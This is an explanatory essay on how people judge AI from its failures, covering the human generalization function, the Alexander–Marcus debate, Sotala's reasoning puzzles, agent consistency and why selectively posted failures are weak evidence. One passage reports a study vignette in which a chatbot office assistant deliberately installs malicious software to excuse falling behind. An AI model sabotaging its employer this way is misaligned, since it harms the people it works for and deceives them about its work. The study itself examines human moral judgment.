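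The tasks also differed. Mathematics problems range from sums that almost everyone can do to questions that most adults get wrong, but even the most complex diagram had only a handful of boxes and arrows. People may judge an AI less harshly for failing to draw a simple diagram than for failing a simple sum.

Participants in the diagram experiment also saw ten attempts and then a summary that included the percentage of failures. Someone who knows that a tool failed three times out of ten has less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it made. The parents who watched Dewey saw only five conversations and no summary, and a person looking at a single screenshot of an AI failure has even less information. If seeing an error rate does weaken human projection, projection should be strongest when people see only a screenshot, but neither experiment tested this directly.

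The experiments suggest that failing at an easy task lowers people's opinion of an AI more than failing at a hard one, but that the difference is often smaller than the effect of failing at all. Müller's participants followed this pattern, taking off 29 points for a mistake and 12 more if it was obvious. The main exception is Dewey, which lost nearly twice as much of the parents' trust after strange misunderstandings as after reasonable ones.

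#### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which separates two things that make an AI easier to rely on. *Alignment* here means how well the AI's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expects. (In AI safety, the word usually means getting AI systems to act on human intentions.) *Clarity* is how sure the user is about what the AI can and can't do.

Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations are right needs only a few examples to confirm them. A user can also reach clarity through long experience, or because a strange pattern is easy to spot. For example, a tool that fails on every simple diagram and succeeds on every complex one is badly aligned with most people's expectations, but its pattern of failure is perfectly clear. Anyone who notices the pattern can use the tool for complex diagrams and draw the simple ones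 by hand.

The pattern was easy to notice in the experiment because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the failures came together at the beginning or the end. Failures on easy diagrams were therefore surprising but not confusing, which may be why they had so little effect on bids. To test this, the researchers propose an experiment in which the failures are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect a pattern people can't see to put them off more than one that merely surprises them.

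Chatbots' failures, such as GPT-4o's inconsistent advice about headaches, are usually closer to the kind that is hard to notice. Even people who no longer expect AI to find the same things easy as they do will struggle to learn a better rule for predicting what it can do from such mistakes.

One remedy is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Madhavan and her co-authors recommended this in 2006 for people who work with automated aids, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest simple disclaimers about a chatbot's pattern of performance. These notices would have to be specific, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. They would also need updating whenever the model changed.

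## Carrying a verdict from one task to others

Someone who catches a chatbot getting a sum wrong may stop trusting it with other tasks, such as recipes, or stop trusting other chatbots with sums. Some experiments suggest that people rarely do either, while others suggest that they readily do both.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe the process with a simple notation. A person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly is b(x | f), a number between 0 and 1. After the person sees how the model answered another question, *x′*, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The *human generalization function* is the rule that produces this new belief, and the change is

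Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Suppose someone gives a chatbot a 70% chance of correctly naming the capital of Syria, then sees it get the capital of Peru wrong and lowers the estimate to 50%, a change of −0.2. If the chatbot had instead got a question about a television comedy wrong, the person might have kept the estimate at 70%, a change of zero.

To measure these changes, the researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 judgments in total. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test AI, including school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles.

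When a pilot survey paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's estimates. To study the changes, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change estimates, and showed participants more of those. The full set of judgments therefore contains far more changes than random pairs would produce.

The changes followed a pattern. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the model's earlier answer was correct. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a sitcom wouldn't affect beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted more changes after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%). Both percentages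 are probably too high for everyday questions, since BERT was trained on a survey that favoured changes.

Some predictions fit human projection. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the LLM would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained a judgment by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

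### How a better model can do worse

People use these beliefs to decide which jobs to give a model, and a wrong guess can cancel out the advantage of a better model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first, so it is at least as good as A on every question.

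Suppose a user works out that A can do only arithmetic, and gives it nothing else. The same user sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

| Model | Questions it receives | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

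A standard test gives both models the same questions, so B could never score lower than A. In use, the score is

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f),

where h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because *h* depends on what the user believes about each model, B can end up with questions that A never receives.

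B still gives 100 more right answers than A, so the user may be better off with it. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *c*, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100*c*. B is better when *c* is below 1, as it might be for someone who wants ideas for a quiz. For someone calculating doses of medicine, *c* would be above 1, which makes A better.

The paper also proves that this reversal can happen with any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, provided that the better one isn't perfect and the weaker one gets something right. The proof uses a hypothetical user who gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show how often real users cause the reversal.

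To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with BERT's predictions of what people would believe. For each question, the score was

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *b* is the predicted belief, *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. At this setting GPT-4 came first, with an average score of 0.569 after scaling, and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. An α of 99 suits a user who wants to be 99% sure. Here the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

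Vafa and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The gap between first and last is only 0.013, and GPT-4 was still ahead when the user wanted to be 90% sure. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The scaling also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. Judging by the scores, people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong, which is far too low for anyone who wants to be 99% sure. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to use a model, and all eight models are now obsolete.

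A smaller test in the same paper, using 585 pairs of questions in chemistry and logic, supports the more general point that people find AI harder to predict than other people. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, humans' answers were right more often than a language model's.

### Do people expect AI to be good at everything?

In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people think of an AI as having one ability or several (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*). They asked 203 people in the United States to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that did about as well as the people on each topic, so a difference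 in ability couldn't explain a difference between the estimates for AI systems and for other people.

Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates, mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions per set above an equally accurate person.

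The researchers analyzed the estimates with item response theory, which explains a score by the difference between ability and difficulty. They compared two versions:

- one ability: expected score = F(a − d)
- four abilities: expected score = F(a<sub>topic</sub> − d)

Here *a* is the ability that a participant attributes to the AI or person, *d* is the difficulty of the set, and F turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12. The version with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better. On average, it assigned about 10% more probability to their actual estimates for AI and 7% more to those for humans. People therefore don't quite believe in the single level of ability that Dreyfuss and Raux assume in their model.

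They did, however, expect an AI that was strong in one of the four abilities to be strong in the others. Their estimates of the four abilities were significantly more correlated for AI than for people, even among participants who had seen the scores, although the true correlations were similar for both. For example, participants who judged one of the less accurate AIs lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics after the first round of scores. They had already been underestimating it at mathematics and video games, so lowering those estimates made them less accurate.

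### From one task to the next

Trivia topics all involve answering short questions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used three tasks that differ much more: finding grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. In the study, 240 adults in the United States did ten rounds of each task with the same assistant, in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the assistant would be right next time. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

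Participants whose estimate of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that people carry their expectations from one task into the next.

But someone who trusts machines in general would give high estimates in every task without carrying anything over. Among the participants, each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which chance could easily explain. This comparison could also have missed a real effect, because each person changed tasks only twice.

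The assistant's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the order of the tasks was random and so unrelated to how trusting a participant was. Recent experience had a modest effect on expectations for a different task. For each extra 10 points of accuracy in one task, the starting estimate in the next was 0.9 points higher. Someone who came from the picture task therefore started about 5 points higher than someone who came from the grammar task, given the 60-point gap in accuracy between the two tasks (0.088 × 60 = 5.3).

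People were also cautious within a single task. They revised their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief.

### From one system to others

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents would get, and one woman's allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, showed 205 people a news article about the case. Some read an altered version in which a person had made the decision. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

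The gap was also about half a point in two similar studies, one with a representative national sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology. The paper reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one of them, people who did better on a 16-question test about AI generalized just as much as those who did worse.

Everyone in the Arkansas study read about a failure, so the gap might only mean that people thought less of algorithms to begin with. A later study with 403 people makes this less likely. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. This lowered the average rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained after the explanation. But these participants also read that it would be hard to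 put the algorithms in one group, which comes close to telling them not to generalize.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than human officials are, and participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for officials. The extra distrust disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. A person's involvement justifies more confidence only if that person catches the algorithm's mistakes, which people often fail to do.

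Generalizing this way could cost people money. In a study of 201 parents and expectant parents, those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits in their own state than those who had read about a person's. Reluctance averaged 3.97 out of 7 in the algorithm group and 2.93 in the other.

#### Does one chatbot's failure affect the others?

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this with chatbots, though it used deliberate misconduct rather than a mistake. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either installed malicious software on purpose, to have an excuse for falling behind, or followed normal procedure. People who read about the sabotage judged that assistant, and other assistants of the same kind, to be less moral. The effect on judgments of the wider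 group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. Sabotage by an AI still lowered opinions of AIs, but sabotage by a human didn't lower opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It could also be partly reasonable, because most people have known far more humans than AIs, so one more example should change their view of humans less.

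Ordinary poor performance may also put people off other algorithms. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm do badly became less willing to use unrelated ones, according to Biswas and colleagues. Neither experiment measured whether an everyday error by ChatGPT, such as a wrong date, makes people trust Claude or Gemini less.

### Why the results seem to conflict

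The finding that most pairs of questions change nothing seems hard to square with the finding that one story about Arkansas affects opinions of an algorithm in Kentucky. But participants saw different evidence in each study and judged different things afterwards:

| Study | What people saw | What they judged next |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer | The same model on one other question |
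| Kelly and colleagues | Scores on sets of 12 questions | The same AI on another set |
| Biswas and colleagues | Ten answers, with corrections | The same assistant on a new task |
| Longoni and colleagues | A report of a serious failure | Another algorithm doing the same or similar work |
| Manoli and colleagues | A story about sabotage | The morals of other chatbots, or of AIs in general |

The Kentucky algorithm was new but did the same job as the one in Arkansas, whereas two questions drawn at random from 79 tasks usually have little to do with each other. People were much more likely to change their estimates when the questions were related, as with chemistry and metabolism. So someone can believe that all benefits algorithms make the same mistakes and still see no link between a chatbot's knowledge of sitcoms and its arithmetic.

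The amount of evidence also matters. In the experiment with three tasks, the assistant got six more answers right out of ten on pictures than on grammar, and this raised the next starting estimate by 5.3 points, or about 0.9 points per extra correct answer. A person who saw only one answer would probably not change an estimate by less than a point, so the survey would record no change.

An average can also hide how many people changed their minds. If three people in ten lower their estimate by 10 points and the other seven keep theirs the same, the average falls by 3 points.

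### When generalizing makes sense

Extending a verdict to a new case is reasonable when the cause of the original failure is likely to be present there too. The clearest example is two products built on the same model. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, point out that a few models run a huge range of apps under other names, and that users often can't tell which model they are using. An error in a language-learning app may therefore be good evidence about another company's office assistant.

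Even a user who doesn't know whether two apps share a model has some reason to generalize. Suppose that the model in the first app fails a certain kind of question 80% of the time, that other models fail it 20% of the time, and that there is an even chance that the second app uses the same model. The expected failure rate in the second app is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

The estimate should fall to 20% if the user finds out that the apps use different models, and rise to about 80% if they use the same one. The second figure is approximate because each company adds its own hidden instructions, which can change the answers.

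Models from different companies can also share a weakness, because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar text. Someone who saw ChatGPT fail the car wash question in February 2026 would have been right to expect most other chatbots to fail it too, as Opper's test showed. But that failure would have given them little reason to expect those chatbots to be bad at translation.

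A failure on one task helps predict failure on another if both depend on the same step. A chatbot that misreads a table of train times may also misread a table of prices, but the error has little bearing on whether it can write a polite letter. Users can't always tell which tasks share a step. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama 2, an older model from Meta, correctly tracked football players' positions as they swapped places, then failed an almost identical problem. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

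The label "AI" is a much weaker reason to generalize from one system to another than a shared model or a shared step. A state may calculate benefits with a fixed formula that contains no language model. If that formula cuts someone's care by mistake, people in the state have good reason to check other decisions made with it, but they have learned almost nothing about whether ChatGPT can summarize a report.

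## What a single failure can and cannot show

Specialists also disagree about how far to generalize from an AI failure. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus looked at the same wrong answers and drew opposite conclusions about the future of AI.

### Alexander and Marcus

The argument began with DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's new image generator, which often muddled the parts of a complicated scene. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander predicted that slightly better models would soon fix most of these mistakes. He based this on what had happened to the lists of errors that Marcus and Ernest Davis had published about earlier language models. His argument went roughly like this:

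1. A company releases an AI that does amazing things, and a critic shows that it fails at something trivial.
2. The critic says that the trivial task requires true intelligence, which a pattern-matching program doesn't have.
3. Within a few months or years, a bigger pattern-matching program does the task.
4. The task therefore didn't require anything that such programs lack.
5. Critics move on to slightly harder tasks and make the same claim, which has been wrong each time, so the latest failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

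Alexander took six questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and gave them to a newer version, which clearly got four right. It correctly answered that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there, but it again answered that a lawyer with stained trousers could wear a bathing suit to court.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied with an argument of his own:

1. The published questions were only samples of broad types of problem, such as physical, social and biological reasoning.
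2. Newer models get more of the old questions right because they have learned from more text, and perhaps because developers trained them on the published questions.
3. Anyone who tries can still easily find new questions of the same types that the models get wrong.
4. The models therefore still lack what they lacked before, an internal model of how the world works.

One of his examples was a question Davis had just asked GPT-3 about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. The model's answer was nine months, with the explanation that burying the cow would take a few hours and a new cow would take nine months to be born.

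Davis also pointed out that Alexander had repeated only the questions the old version got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new version had got worse at others. Such a test can also show improvement by chance. If a model gets each question right half the time, it will get about half of its failed questions right on a second attempt, even if nobody has changed it. It would get at least four out of six right 34% of the time. When Davis tried the full set of questions on the newer version, it gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some earlier mistakes, but some of its other answers had got worse.

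Marcus and Alexander agreed on more than their tone suggested. Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day if they had full access to GPT-4. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. The two disagreed about whether the failures meant that AI needed a fundamentally new approach. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the probability at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and called the failures "evidence (not proof)". He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, the same as GPT-3 but bigger, could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films.

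Alexander was right that individual failures would be fixed. When the argument resumed in 2025, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that models now correctly answered the examples Marcus had once used against GPT-2. Marcus was also right that new failures would keep turning up, as the car wash question did nearly four years later. But "physical reasoning" covers so many questions that an imperfect system will always get some of them wrong, so finding a new failure doesn't show that the cause is the same as in 2022.

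The progress since then doesn't settle whether making models bigger was enough, because developers also trained them to reason at length before answering and to write and run programs. Marcus had said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. Alexander can point out that today's systems are still built around language models, and Marcus can reply that the models are no longer used on their own.

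### The bet on image generation

A reader called Vitor told Alexander that DALL-E 2 made mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might be as hard as building a fully intelligent machine. They bet $100 on whether an image generator could draw five complicated scenes by June 2025. One, in the style of a stained glass window, had to show a woman standing in a library while a raven with a key in its beak sat on her shoulder. The generator had ten attempts at each scene, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one correct picture for at least three of the five.

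In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that he had won a bet on AI image generation, but an independent evaluation of the pictures found that he had not. Edwin Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that two newer generators also fell short. In one set, nine out of ten pictures correctly showed a cat in a top hat, but in another, most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Alexander (2025) explains in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT's GPT-4o finally won the bet for him.

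The rules tested whether a model could draw such scenes, but not how often it would. A generator that gets each scene right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and about a 99% chance of doing so for at least three scenes out of five. This was a fair test of Vitor's doubts, because he had questioned whether models of this kind could draw such scenes at all.

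In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. He preferred fresh prompts because developers can train on famous ones. In *Image generation*, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for horses riding astronauts, and all four pictures were wrong.

Marcus's and Alexander's results could both be correct for the same model. A generator with a 20% success rate would have a 41% chance of failing four times in a row (0.8⁴), but it would almost certainly win the bet.

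### Sotala's argument from surprising failures

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) expected companies to fix the failures he described and argued that fixing them would prove nothing.

One of his examples is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. He asked five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. All five made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer as the minimum. The minimum is 15. The pieces have to travel a total of 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15 squares, so no solution can be shorter.

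Sotala also quotes someone who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item in the jacket's pocket.

He finds these failures surprising because the same models can do much harder things. He is certain that developers could train a model to do any of these tasks, but it worries him that models hadn't already learned them from all their other training. He concludes that models often apply a familiar pattern because they fail to detect how a problem differs from it, and that a generally intelligent system would have to detect such differences. He says that if a future model passed every test in his post, this would "provide zero evidence" of progress towards general intelligence, because the developers might have trained it on those tests.

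#### Could anything prove him wrong?

If failures on these tasks count in favour of the claim and successes don't count against it, no result on them can refute it. One commenter had made a similar list of challenges, and models improved dramatically on them within four months. Sotala replied that he expected models that had learned his examples to keep failing at other important tasks in puzzling ways. He wasn't predicting that models would never do any particular task. Any imperfect system will almost certainly fail in some puzzling way, so his prediction needs a number, such as how often these failures occur on tasks the tester chose beforehand.

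Sotala said he would change his mind if bigger models again became much better at handling unfamiliar problems. He had been about 70% confident that models trained to reason at length wouldn't change the overall picture, but he lowered this to 30% at most after discussing objections in the comments.

The same commenter suggested testing models on randomly generated questions. The sliding puzzle suits this well because its six different pieces can occupy nine squares in 60,480 ways, giving more than 3.6 billion pairs of starting and target arrangements. A tester could pick 100 pairs at random, find the shortest solutions with an ordinary program and keep the puzzles private. A model that solved Sotala's puzzle every time but only 40 of the new ones would probably have learned the example, while one that solved 95 of the new ones would have learned how to do such puzzles.

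That still wouldn't show that the model could handle other unfamiliar problems. The tester would need new kinds of task to show that, and nobody has a principled way to tell which tasks are new to a model that has read much of what people have written. People should take the test too. One commenter solved the sliding puzzle using only text, as a language model would, and kept losing track of the pieces before finding the 15-move solution.

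#### How later models did

Readers of Sotala's post tried some of his tasks on other models during 2025. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini solved the sliding puzzle, and o1 and o3 did so by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same method but answered 23, apparently without running any program. At tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 still fell for the usual trap when it answered quickly, but won when it reasoned first. The comments also described a new failure, in which Claude Opus 4 was asked whether a coach had kept messages to a maximum of ten sentences and repeatedly complained that messages were too short.

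These were mostly single conversations with models no later than GPT-5, so they don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 would fail. One part of Sotala's forecast has already failed in mathematics. He expected test scores to rise but few new results to follow, and Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Sotala did expect the most progress in subjects like mathematics, where computers can check answers. Writing a consistent story is a better test of his view, but it is much harder to score.

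The July 2026 test with new scenarios like the car wash question comes closest to what the commenter proposed. The two best models in the test got every scenario of that type right, which is good evidence that they had learned more than the famous example.

### What one result tells us

One wrong answer shows that a system can make mistakes, but not that it can't do the task. Claude failed to solve a sliding puzzle because it didn't use a method it knew. When Sotala asked it how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it the puzzle, it named a suitable method, then wrote a program and found the 15-move solution.

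One checked success shows that a system can do a task, but a single success or failure doesn't show how often the system fails. A failure on one randomly chosen question would be surprising only if the system failed less than about 5% of the time, so almost any failure rate from 5% to 100% remains plausible. A single success leaves an equally wide range.

#### Will it fail again?

How much a failure tells us about the next attempt depends on how consistent the system is. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by giving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools, five attempts at each task. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, then

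consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 for consistency if an agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Take two agents that are both right 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds on four out of five attempts at every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If the first agent fails a task, it will fail that task again, whereas the second has an 80% chance of succeeding on its next attempt.

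The study first appeared in February 2026, and its current version covers 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose steadily on both sets. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. This measure combines consistency, resistance to rewording and faults, and how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it is right. Consistency remained low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

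Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows the same measures, reports a large gap for all models between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. For the second agent in the example, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is over 99.9%, but the chance of five successes is 33% (0.8⁵). Someone who runs this agent five times will almost always find a success to show, and about two-thirds of the time will also find a failure.

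The study used only one software set-up for each set of tasks, and 26 tasks is a small number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of agents can change depending on which tasks are sampled and how hard they are. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version, though the corrected paper still finds only small gains in reliability.

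In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Reliability might not matter if accuracy became high enough, but they think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. They also admit that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt this because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

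### When someone went looking for the failure

The same wrong answer can be strong or weak evidence about a system's error rate, depending on how someone found it. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.1% of prompts, and we want to know which. If we try one random prompt and the model fails, that failure is ten times as likely if the rate is 1%. If both rates seemed equally likely before, the chance that the rate is 1% is now 10/11, or about 91%.

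Now suppose that someone tries 1,000 prompts and posts a failure if there is one. The chance of having something to post is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996% at an error rate of 1%

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% at an error rate of 0.1%.

The post is only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate, so the chance that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to 61%. If the post came from a search of 10,000 prompts, we would learn practically nothing from it, because a failure would be almost certain at either rate.

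A reader who knows how many prompts the person tried can learn much more:

| What the reader learns | Chance at a 1% error rate | Chance at a 0.1% error rate | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt failed | 1% | 0.1% | 1%, by 10 to 1 |
| At least one of 1,000 failed | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1%, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Exactly one of 1,000 failed | 0.04% | 37% | 0.1%, by about 840 to 1 |
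| None of 1,000 failed | 0.004% | 37% | 0.1%, by about 8,500 to 1 |

A screenshot of one failure is weak evidence that a chatbot has a higher error rate rather than a lower one. With the caption "the only failure in 1,000 attempts", the same screenshot is strong evidence for the lower rate. A search that finds no failures is even more informative, but people rarely post screenshots of sensible answers.

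The calculation assumes ordinary prompts. Failures on prompts that someone chose to cause trouble say even less about everyday use.

Marcus's proposed bet on GPT-4 had the same weakness. If he and Davis had tried 200 ordinary prompts in a day, they would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one failure in a model that was right 99% of the time. He did promise "lots" of failures, which is harder, but without an agreed number of prompts, even lots of failures wouldn't have given a failure rate. Their earlier work on GPT-3 was more informative than the bet would have been. They tested about 150 examples and published all of them, so readers could count the successes as well as the failures. Their later public collection included only failures.

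#### Successes that someone went looking for

The table also applies to impressive results. Suppose a model can solve either 1% or 0.1% of the open problems in some field, and a company tries it on 1,000 of them. The company will almost certainly have a success to announce if the rate is 1%, and will have one 63% of the time if the rate is 0.1%. The announcement therefore barely helps us tell which rate is correct.

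Whether a low success rate matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If a model's attempts at a proof succeed 1% of the time and a program such as Lean rejects the bad ones, a mathematician can run 1,000 attempts and be nearly certain of getting a valid proof. The 990 or so failures only use up computing time. An airline can't use a model with the same success rate to handle refunds, because each customer gets the first answer and nobody throws away the wrong ones.

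Many uses fall in between. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code before running it can tolerate a fair number of errors. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but isn't fit to work unsupervised. A video of that agent completing a task wouldn't show its error rate, which an airline would need to know before relying on the agent without checking its work.

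## What people learn from their own use, the news and fiction

Few non-experts see the results of systematic tests of AI. They form their impressions from the products they have tried, news stories, films and what they have heard about how the products work.

### Personal use

About half of American adults have no regular experience of chatbots to judge from. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. A Pew chart from the survey, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), shows that 51% didn't use chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly.

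A survey a month later by the nonprofit Fathom seems to contradict this, finding that nearly two-thirds of Americans used AI at least weekly (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026). Much of the gap probably arises because "AI" covers more than "chatbots". When Gottfried and colleagues asked how often people interacted with AI of any kind, nearly four in ten said at least several times a day and another three in ten said once a day or several times a week, which together is close to Fathom's figure. Six in ten also said they read the AI summaries above search results, which is more than use chatbots.

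About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, which is the most common use. Among people with jobs, 38% use them for work. A quarter or fewer use them for fun, pictures or medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. In September 2025, Which? surveyed people in Britain who used AI search tools in their personal lives and found that 55% used them for knowledge or advice, 35% for health and 32% for help with writing.

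People who ask a chatbot for information often miss its errors because they don't already know the answer. Pew Research Center found that about half of people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. Their answers leave out errors they didn't notice and may include true stories they wrongly doubted.

Personal use can also hide what a system does well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a 2024 trial that randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4. They scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A doctor in the trial could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 was little help with diagnosis. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor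 and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and compared their answers with records of how they used it. Those who handed over whole tasks more often tended to say that AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by watching Claude finish the tasks, or they may have handed the tasks over because they already believed Claude could do them.

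### Free products and weaker models

A common explanation for public doubts about AI is that most people have only seen weak or outdated models. This is right only if people mostly use weaker models, those models do noticeably worse at the things people ask for, and people judge AI in general by the results.

Some evidence supports the first part. Anthropic reports that Opus, its most capable family of models in the comparison, handled 54% of sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, but only 10% in ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. These are shares of conversations, not of people, and the same person may use both products. Also, at most about one in ten American adults use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. These survey figures don't separate subscribers from people on free plans, so we can't tell from them how many Americans have only seen a free model.

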